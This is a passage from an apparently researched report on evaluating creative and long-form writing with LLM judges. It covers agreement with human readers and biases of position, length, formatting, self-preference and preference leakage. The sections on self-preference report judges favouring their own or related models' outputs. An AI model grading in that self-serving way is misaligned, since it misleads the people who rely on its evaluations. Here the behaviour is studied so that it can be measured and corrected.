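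Someone who tries only the top three models, a, b and c, will find their favourite if they belong to the mixed population, but 40% of the divided population will find the three models they like least. For a writing leaderboard, the divided population might consist of readers who like spare prose and readers who like ornate prose. Those who like ornate prose could not tell from the ranking that the best model for them is f, in last place.

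Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of the top k models passes if, for each model left off, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. The limit for a top three is one-third, so the list a, b, c fails in the divided population, where 40% prefer f to all three.

Their alternative leaderboard chooses models in rounds. It picks a few that suit many users, sets aside the users who are now well served, and repeats for the rest. For the version that selects a single list of k models, the mathematical guarantee limits the share of users who would all prefer the same omitted model to roughly 16/k. For a top ten, that limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The method did better than its guarantee in simulations, but it needs far more than one comparison from each user.

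It is less clear how badly existing leaderboards fail the test. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) took 20 leading models from Chatbot Arena and simulated groups of users whose tastes followed the rankings for different kinds of prompt. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed at the top four and top five in some settings. This shows that failure is possible with realistic rankings, but not how often it happens with real people.

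Data on real voters point the same way but are hard to interpret. *SlopBench* (2026) reports a study by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 arena voters. The correlation between a voter's ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04, or almost none. With sequential Elo, the average rose to 0.43. The voters' tastes were the same in both calculations, so part of the apparent disagreement probably comes from fitting rankings to a small number of votes, though a correlation of 0.43 still leaves plenty of room for voters to differ.

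A leaderboard with one LLM judge can't use Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy, because it has no population of readers to represent. Its verdicts all come from one model with one set of instructions, so more comparisons would only measure that model's preferences more precisely. The EQ-Bench documentation quoted in the Japanese guide warns that the judge has its own taste and biases, and advises users to look at the writing for themselves.

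## How far judges agree with human readers

Researchers test whether a judge agrees with human readers by giving both the same texts and comparing their verdicts. The share of verdicts that match is called raw agreement.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Two judges who know nothing about writing will still agree some of the time. If both toss coins to choose between two stories, they will pick the same one in half the pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce:

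κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge picks the same story as human readers in 73% of pairs, and the pairs are balanced so that the readers' choice comes first in half of them. Chance agreement is then 50%, and κ = (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. If two raters each pass 90% of stories, they will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. High raw agreement is therefore easy to reach when rubric marks cluster around a few values. Adding more possible verdicts lowers chance agreement. With three equally common verdicts it is 33%, so the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included gives a kappa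 of about 0.49. Their better-known figure of 85%, which excludes ties, gives about 0.70.

### Short stories

The largest of these tests, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post stories and vote on them. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories written by people, with the stories averaging 550 words each. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as the better.

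Upvotes also depend on how long a story has been online, so the researchers only used pairs in which the newer story had more upvotes. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

Each LLM judge read every pair in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the voters most often, 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 70%, and the weakest judge, a small Llama model, 58%. Fein and colleagues also used 43,827 older pairs from the same forum to train reward models, which learn to predict what text people will prefer. The best two reached 78%, a kappa of 0.56. Given the number of pairs judged, the margin of error is about two points, so the five-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance.

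Some of that gain probably comes from learning Reddit users' tastes. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. They also tested their best reward model on five other sets of writing preferences, which consist largely of edited LLM text. Compared with the 50% expected from guessing, it scored 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

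A final experiment tested the reward model on new machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories from each set of 64. They chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. However, the figure counts individual votes, which would be split even if the reward model had always picked the story that most people preferred.

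Unlike votes on a pair, separate marks for each quality can show where the judge and the readers disagree. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected marks from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities. The marks covered 100 stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 115 volunteer readers supplied 441 sets of marks, about 2.2 per story. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, marked each quality in a separate request so that one mark would not influence the next.

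Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order each pair of stories. It is 1 if they always choose the same order, −1 if they always choose opposite orders, and 0 if they do each equally often. On the human-written stories, tau was highest for elaboration, meaning richness of detail, at 0.31. Without ties, that would mean the same order in about 66% of pairs. Tau was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

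The result for the machine-written stories matters more for leaderboards, which mostly compare models with one another. The judge gave all 100 of these stories full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so those marks provide no basis for ranking the models.

The study tested only one judge, and a fairly old one. Few readers rated each story, so the human averages are noisy and even a perfect judge would fall well short of 1. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers who could choose an Italian translation, which may have added noise. But noise doesn't easily explain why the judge tracked readers on detail and not on surprise, unless the readers disagreed far more about surprise.

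### Long documents

Chen and colleagues combined six sets of expert-labelled documents into the benchmark LongJudgeBench. Three experts scored each plain-text research report, and two annotators scored each report with its original layout. Doctoral researchers ranked four surveys of the scientific literature on each of 41 topics. Professional evaluators marked the creative pieces after eight hours of training, and eight graduate students compared medical reviews for insight. In the sixth set, annotators checked whether a long chain of reasoning reached the correct answer.

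The table shows the average accuracy of eight judges, measured as raw agreement with the experts. One model counts as two judges because it ran both with and without extended reasoning. A reference is a correct answer, an expert's report or similar material that the judge can consult.

| Documents | Median tokens | Plain prompt | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research reports, plain text | 9,605 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
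| Research reports with layout | 9,610 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 35,949 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 35,949 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | 2,179 | 58% | 58% | – |
| Medical reviews, insight | 4,516 | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Correctness of reasoning | 1,693 | 55% | 55% | 82% |

References helped most where the judge only had to check an answer against the correct one. A rubric added 16 points on the plain-text reports, which the experts had also scored on stated criteria such as comprehensiveness and readability. But rubrics lowered accuracy on the content of surveys and on medical insight, and did not change it on creative writing. On average, the judge was slightly less accurate with both a rubric and a reference than with the reference alone.

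A judge can score below 50% without being worse than guessing, because it counts as an error when the judge gives two reports the same mark and the experts did not, when it refuses to answer, or when a document is too long for it to process. On the reports with layout, average accuracy was 42% with a plain prompt, but every judge's ranking correlated positively with the experts', with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35.

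The creative-writing set bears most directly on writing leaderboards. The best judge, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, agreed with the evaluators on 64% of pairs, a kappa of 0.28. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 51%. The set includes only pairs with a clear human preference. At least two of three evaluators had to agree on the better piece, and its score had to be at least a point higher on a scale from 0 to 3. The set also excludes pieces with factual or grammatical errors and matches each pair for length, so the judges had to rely on style, originality and emotional force. This probably explains why they did worse than on LitBench. The set has only 263 pairs, so each percentage has a margin of error of about six points.

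Length by itself explains little of this. Chen and colleagues divided each set into quarters by length and tested four strong judges on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer for the reports with layout, the surveys and the reasoning checks, but not for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces.

A longer report contains more material that can distract a judge from what is missing. Qwen3-Max gave high scores to two long reports with faults that would have been hard to miss in a 200-word answer. The first responded to a user who asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. It ran to about 12,000 tokens, nearly all of it on general methods, and dealt with the uncertain orientation in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87. The second report, at 14,000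 tokens, described the wrong one of two similarly named streaming technologies. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, and the human score was 5.37.

### Professional writers and ornate prose

A tougher test of EQ-Bench's judge is Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, which ranks models by the votes of professional screenwriters, poets, copy editors and other experienced writers. They made over 5,000 blind comparisons on prompts ranging from bedtime stories to emails to landlords. In the August 2026 standings, Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1118. The next four models, including the open-weight Kimi K3 at 1066, were within nine points of one another, and each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

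Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". On balanced pairs without ties, that would be worse than chance. But "as little as" suggests that this was the lowest of several results, and Surge AI doesn't say how many comparisons it made. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, giving a range of 33% to 53%. Surge AI also says the judge was Claude 3.7, which is older than the Claude Sonnet 4 that EQ-Bench now uses. The company sells human evaluation to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic judges fail.

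In its main example, the prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct, then second on EQ-Bench, opened its story by comparing time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". An expert counted four metaphors in the first five sentences, found the ending close to gibberish, and pointed out that the story continues until the narrator has a law degree and an ex-wife. All the experts preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash.

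EQ-Bench's judge preferred Kimi's story on seven of nine criteria, with three to five plus signs on each and 28 in total. It preferred Gemini's on the other two, avoiding verbosity and avoiding poetic overload, with three plus signs in total. So the judge did detect the excess when a criterion covered it, but the same ornament seems to have improved the story's results on other criteria. By August 2026, Kimi K2 Instruct ranked 33rd of 35 models in the experts' votes, although many of those above it were newer.

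In another example, a user wanted a text message to end a relationship. The judge preferred a reply with numbered sections and headings, and praised its clear organisation. Surge chose these examples to support its argument, and this one is far from the fiction that EQ-Bench was designed for. The examples show that the judge can make large mistakes, but not how often.

### Crowds, experts and disagreement among readers

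No judge can agree with every reader when readers disagree with one another. How much readers agree depends on who they are and what they are asked to decide.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and language models imitated 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then compared one human and one machine excerpt without knowing which was which. Agreement on writing quality (kappa) was 0.41 among 28 readers from graduate creative-writing programmes and 0.08 among 516 college-educated general readers. On balanced pairs, a kappa of 0.08 means two readers agree 54% of the time.

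The general readers as a group leaned towards the machine excerpts, picking them in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model, while the trained readers strongly preferred the human ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons readers gave in an experiment of the same design, where the experts chose the human excerpt 82.7% of the time. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning.

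After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine excerpts 62% of the time, so they were not rejecting excerpts just because a machine had written them.

People agree more when the task is better defined. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared short factual answers with a reference answer beside them, and their kappa was about 0.65. Three additional people with doctorates then matched the resulting labels 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the best automatic judge. Human disagreement can't explain that gap, which arose partly because the automatic judges hardly ever called a tie. When people had called two answers equal, the automatic judges agreed in at most 15% of cases.

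Experts can also agree closely about less factual writing. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing scored texts by language models, with two people scoring each text, and reached a kappa of 0.71. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to pick the more creative of two examples, drawn from film plots, practical problem-solving and research ideas. The students matched the dataset's labels 73% of the time, the same as the best untrained judge on LitBench. The film-plot labels counted human plots as creative and machine plots as uncreative, so some of the students' disagreements with those labels may have been reasonable.

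Disagreement among readers can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose each reader has the same fixed probability of picking the story most readers would prefer, and their mistakes are independent. On balanced pairs, the kappa between any two raters is then the product of each one's kappa with the majority preference. If two readers agree 70% of the time, their kappa is 0.40, and each has a kappa of √0.40 = 0.63 with the majority. A judge that agrees with single readers 73% of the time has a kappa of 0.46 with them, so its kappa with the majority is 0.46/0.63 = 0.73. It would pick the majority's choice 86% of the time, and a typical reader would do so 82% of the time. LitBench's vote totals already combine many readers, so its 73% agreement figure needs less correction.

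Whether crowds or experts are the right standard depends partly on what the ranking is for. Surge AI objects that visitors to public voting sites often spend only seconds on each pair of texts and miss mistakes, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Paying general readers to read closely would prevent much of this carelessness, but their tastes would still differ from those of experts. A company that sells bedtime stories has good reason to care what ordinary readers enjoy, while the editor of a literary magazine would learn more from experts. Where the two groups prefer opposite texts, a judge that agrees with one must disagree with the other, so an agreement figure means little without a description of the readers.

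### How random error shrinks a gap

A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank models correctly, because random errors partly cancel out over many pairs. But random errors also make the models look more alike than they are.

Suppose readers would prefer model A's story to model B's on 70% of prompts, and the judge picks the readers' choice 73% of the time. A wins a comparison either when its story is better and the judge is right, or when its story is worse and the judge is wrong:

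0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.592

A therefore appears to win 59% of comparisons. On the Elo scale, a true lead of 147 points shrinks to about 65. In general, if p is the true win rate and a is the judge's accuracy:

apparent win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

The factor 2a − 1 is the judge's kappa on balanced pairs. Here it is 0.46, so a 20-point margin over an even split shrinks to 9.2 points.

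The next table applies the formula to three levels of accuracy. The best judge on LongJudgeBench's creative writing reached 64%, LitBench reports 73%, and WritingBench reports 84% for its own method.

| True win rate | True Elo lead | Lead if the judge is right 64% of the time | 73% | 84% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 53% | 20 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 70% | 147 | 39 | 65 | 97 |
| 76% | 200 | 51 | 85 | 128 |

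A small gap in a judge's ranking is therefore weak evidence that readers would find two models nearly equal. More comparisons would measure the shrunken gap more precisely but would not correct the shrinkage. The shrinkage also makes real differences harder to detect. A test with this judge would need about 230 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that A is better, compared with about 50 for a perfect judge.

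With rubric marks on a ten-point scale, a judge's errors average out if they are too high as often as too low, so the expected gap between two models' mean scores stays the same. The shrinkage comes from turning each noisy impression into a win or a loss.

The calculation assumes that there are no ties, that one group of readers decides which story is better, and that the judge is equally likely to err whichever model wrote the better story and equally accurate on every pair. The last assumption is certainly too simple, because judges do better on lopsided pairs than on close ones. LitBench and LongJudgeBench's creative set both left out pairs that people found close, so a judge is probably less accurate on two evenly matched models than the published figures suggest, which would shrink the apparent gap between the models further. If the errors favour one model, the formula no longer holds,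 and the apparent gap could be larger than the true one or put the weaker model ahead.

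## Systematic biases in model judges

A bias can make two equal models look different, unlike random errors, which make models look more alike than they are. Suppose readers would split evenly between two models, but the judge's bias gives one of them 55% of the wins. By the Elo formula, that model would have a false lead of about 35 points.

If a judge's bias gives one of two equally good models a 55% win rate, more data makes the mistake more convincing. With 96 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 55% from an even split. With 2,000 comparisons, the margin is about 2 points, and the estimated lead is between 20 and 50 Elo points, a range that excludes the true value of zero.

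Researchers detect bias in a model judge by changing something that shouldn't affect its verdict, such as the order of two stories, or by comparing its verdicts with those of people or other judges.

### Order of presentation

In pairwise comparison, a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the texts as well as their content. Researchers measure this by running each comparison twice, with the texts swapped the second time. If the judge picks whichever text comes first both times, its verdict depended on position rather than content.

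Lech Mazur (2026), who also runs the short-story test, showed judges two lightly edited versions of the same story, then swapped their order. The median model chose a different version after the swap in 45% of the pairs on which it gave decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. On average, the models picked the first version 63% of the time. This is a hard case because the two versions are close in quality, and *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that order matters less as the gap in quality widens. But the leading models on a leaderboard are also close in quality, so order affects the comparisons that decide first place.

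The highest of these figures can't be explained by careless judging. If a judge picks the better text with probability p each time, regardless of order, it reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open-weight families on general prompts. The judges reversed themselves on 55% of pairs overall, and Gemma 2 did so on 79%. A judge that ignored the texts and chose the first one 88% of the time would reverse itself about as often as Gemma 2 did.

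The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of those it chose the second. Newer and larger judges tend to lean less towards either position, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports net leans from almost zero to 19 percentage points. A judge with no net lean can still be unstable if it favours the first text on some pairs and the second on others. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of chatbot answers that contain advertising, even the most consistent of eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 24% of the time.

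Soumik (2026), in a later paper also called *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges. But the test used identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict. It shows that the judges recognise copies, but gives little evidence of how position affects their choice between two different stories of similar quality.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie. This removes any consistent advantage for one position, but it discards information. Suppose readers prefer model A's story on 70% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them on half the pairs but chooses by position on the other half. After the swap, A scores 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%, so its measured lead is 70 Elo points instead of the true 147. Swapping doesn't correct a preference for longer texts, because the judge will favour the longer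 text in either position.

### Length

Judges often have good reason to prefer a longer text, because it can contain more substance. To test whether they also reward padding, Soumik used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no real advantage in quality. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Soumik calculated a similar score for formatting by comparing plain prose with the same content in markdown, using the headings and bullet points typical of chatbots.

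| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4, the judge for EQ-Bench Creative Writing, slightly preferred the shorter answer, though with 50 pairs this could be chance. When Soumik cut answers off partway, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found a length bias in three of four judges, and noted that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

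A judge told to penalise wordiness may mark down a long story that needs its length if the judge treats length and verbosity as nearly the same thing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of short answers, corrects for length statistically. It estimates how verdicts depend on the difference in length, then calculates the win rate to expect if the lengths were equal. The correction applies regardless of why one answer is longer, so if the better model writes more because it develops its scenes, it loses part of a real lead. The correction also works poorly when length is part of the task, since a model that writes 3,000 of the 8,000 words requested has failed part of the task. EQ-Bench's cut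 at 4,000 characters needs no estimate, but it removes the ending along with the extra length.

### Style, tone and content

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown. To check whether this was a sensible preference for readable text, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The bias matters more for reports and emails than for fiction, which rarely has headings.

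Changes in spacing alone can affect the mark a model judge gives. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered blank lines, spaces and indentation in student essays without changing the words. Four judges marked the essays from 1 to 6, and only an exact match with the expected mark counted as correct. They tended to do worse on these changes than on paraphrases. The test used only ten essays, and the marks were usually close even when they weren't exact.

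The bias toward ornate prose is harder to study because changing a story's style also changes the story. In the best-known example, from Surge AI, literary devices seem to have raised a story's results even for coherence. A controlled test would need plain and ornate versions of the same scene, with readers' verdicts on both. EQ-Bench's penalties for ornament are a rougher remedy because they have to match the size of the bias. A penalty that is too small leaves ornate prose with an advantage, and one that is too large lets flat prose win, as Rajendhran and colleagues' incoherent model did under the longform rubric.

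Judges also react to subject matter. EQ-Bench's documentation, which Wombatech quotes, warns that its judge "tends to punish [erotica] severely". This is probably because the judge's maker trained it to avoid such material. The documentation also says the judge may favour either cheerful or dark stories, though it is not known which. An editor might share some of these preferences, but in the ranking they appear as differences in skill.

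Preferences like these can determine the ranking when the real differences are small. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 marketing professionals made 11,012 blind comparisons of advertising ideas from 16 models. Based on their choices, the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. Rankings from three LLM judges correlated weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking, and each judge had its own biases. The ideas were at most 50 words long, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging stories and reports.

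### Self-preference

If a Claude judge ranks Claude first, the judge may be biased, or Claude may have written the best stories. Self-preference is the part of the ranking that quality doesn't explain, so measuring it requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from that judge.

Awuni and colleagues show how easily a judge's bias toward its own model family can be confused with differences in answer quality. Their Qwen judge gave answers from Qwen models 16 percentage points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers no extra support. But Qwen's answers were the best in the set and Yi's were the worst, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, compared with 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers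 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other three, which is the same difference.

The preference averaged 6.7 points across the four families. A bonus of that size would give a model 56.7% of the wins against an equally good rival, or a false lead of about 47 Elo points. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Order-swapping may have hidden some of it by turning contradictory verdicts into ties. The preference was 21 points on pairs where the judges were consistent, although those pairs are not a representative sample.

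Familiarity is a likely reason that judges prefer text from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and the judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because text could be both more predictable and better by the judge's standards.

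The results of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. Models in the experiment made selections instead of writing answers, so the judges saw no prose style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Leaderboards can prevent this labelling effect by hiding models' names, but the style of a 3,000-word story is still visible to the judge.

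Tasks with checkable answers allow a stricter test. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". When an answer broke an instruction, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. The bias was considerably worse in pairwise comparison than in rubric scoring. On a medical test with subjective criteria, relative to a majority vote of five judges, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of nearly 5 points out of 100, the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none.

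Some apparent self-preference is poor judging. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how often the judge chooses an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts as self-preference only the amount by which the judge's rate of choosing its own wrong answers exceeds that rate. Fiction has no wrong answers of this kind, so the same check would need human readers to identify the weaker story.

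Neither a judge's ability nor its maker reliably predicts its self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found no strong link between self-preference and ability. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both overrated their own outputs and those of models from the same family. More recently, Tessl, a software company, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored itself 4.6 points higher than other judges did, while GPT-5.5 scored itself 1.5 points lower.

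### ProfBench's bias index

A judge can also treat unrelated models unevenly. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured this on professional reports. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks, each with about 15 to 60 criteria. The closed models o3 and Grok 4 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reports, and the experts decided whether each report met each criterion.

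A judge's bias towards a model is the percentage of criteria the judge passes for that model's writing minus the percentage the experts passed. The bias index is the highest of the three biases minus the lowest.

| Judge | Bias towards o3 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Bias index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +4.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +2.5 | 1.8 |
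| DeepSeek-R1 | −11.6 | −8.8 | −9.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −10.2 | −5.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −0.7 | −2.1 | 13.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | +1.6 | +0.3 | −1.4 | 3.0 |

GPT-4.1 scored all three models leniently, which raised their scores but barely affected their order. Claude Sonnet 4 scored strictly and took 5 points more from Grok 4 than from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1-nano had the worst index in this table and underrated o3, which is also made by OpenAI. With more reasoning, judges generally agreed more closely with the experts but treated the models less evenly, often favouring o3. Wang and colleagues chose the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as their judge and varied its reasoning effort by subject, which lowered the index to 0.5.

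These results rest on about 1,200 verdicts per model, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Most of the criteria are about whether a report contains a specific fact or argument, and only 3% are about style. A judge's taste can affect such verdicts less than it can affect a verdict on whether a story is moving, so a low index on ProfBench is weak evidence that a judge would be fair about fiction.

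### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged these "students" in comparisons between students of different teachers.

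The leakage score measures the percentage by which the win rate a teacher gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates both teachers give that student. If a teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that average. The score averages this excess over both students.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, each teacher would be giving its own student about 62% of the wins, a false lead of 84 Elo points. The score fell as the link between the judge and the training data became weaker:

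| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---:|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same maker | 2.8% |

The students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. Either judge could still be biased, because the score compares two teachers. If both favoured the same style and undervalued everyone else's writing, the score would still be near zero.

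Leakage was strongest when student models imitated their teacher's answers. It fell to 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's choices between two answers, and disappeared when they saw only a few examples in the prompt. Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and no share was clearly safe. It was greater in writing and other open-ended tasks than in mathematics.

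The judges did little better than chance at identifying their students' answers, but a small classifier sorted the answers by teacher with 82% accuracy. The students had therefore picked up recognisable habits, and hiding the models' names would not help with this bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, leakage for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

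The students were small, and the highest scores came from students that learned from a single teacher. A current flagship model learns from many sources, so its gain is probably smaller. Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a real leaderboard, where three Vicuna models, which they class as students of GPT-4, ranked 1.33 places higher on average with GPT-4 as the judge than with human voters. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion.

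### Judge panels and barred judges

A panel of judges from different companies dilutes each judge's self-preference. If five judges count equally and one gives a related model a bonus of 6.7 points, the average rises by only 1.3 points. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families reduced self-preference without reducing accuracy, though some bias remained. A panel's membership can also bias the results. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel with one that included a model related to only one of the two competitors.

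A large panel helps less if its members make the same mistakes. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli that reports a panel of nine judges with two effective votes. Adding judges does not reduce a bias that they all share, such as a preference for markdown. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose adjusting ratings to reduce disagreement between judges, but this can't correct an error on which the judges agree.

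Barring judges from grading models in their own family removes direct self-preference but not preference leakage, because a judge may still grade another company's model that was trained on the judge's text. It can also create a new error, because judges differ in severity. Suppose the panel consists of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with the biases in the ProfBench table. Both judges grade o3 and Grok 4, and DeepSeek-R1, the stricter judge, lowers their scores. If the rules bar DeepSeek-R1 from grading its own reports, only the lenient GPT-4.1 grades them, and those reports gain about 7 points on the others. To prevent this, evaluators have to subtract each judge's average leniency before combining the scores.

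Warning a judge about its bias seems to do little. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 made mistakes in favour of its students more often than against them, by 17.8 percentage points without a warning in the prompt and 18.3 with one. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points, but a writing leaderboard would probably need new human judgments to make the same correction.

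### Effects on comparisons of open and closed models

Many writing leaderboards use a closed judge, but such a judge doesn't favour closed models as a group. A Claude judge may favour Claude models, but it has no such link to GPT or Gemini. If the best closed model on a leaderboard were a Claude, a family preference as large as the average that Awuni and colleagues found would put it about 47 Elo points ahead of an equally good open model, whereas a GPT model in the same position would gain nothing. According to its documentation, EQ-Bench doesn't control for this bias.

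Leakage could help open-weight models instead. If a developer trained an open model on Claude's stories, a Claude judge might prefer that model to a better closed model. Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to estimate how much this helps, and closed models may also have learned from other companies' output.

Some judges are open models. DeepSeek-V3 judged WebNovelBench, where second place went to DeepSeek-R1, which was built from the same base model. WritingBench's judge was a Qwen model trained on Claude's scores, so it was connected to both an open and a closed model family.

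Judges' preferences in style and content do not consistently favor open or closed models either. Ornate prose seems to have helped the open-weight Kimi K2 on EQ-Bench. Penalties for erotica mostly hurt open models, because anyone can retrain downloaded weights for erotic role-play. Length varies more between individual models than between the two groups. On ProfBench, reports averaged about 11,400 characters for the open-weight Qwen3-235B and 4,800 for Kimi K2, compared with 21,600 for the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4,100 for Claude Sonnet 4.

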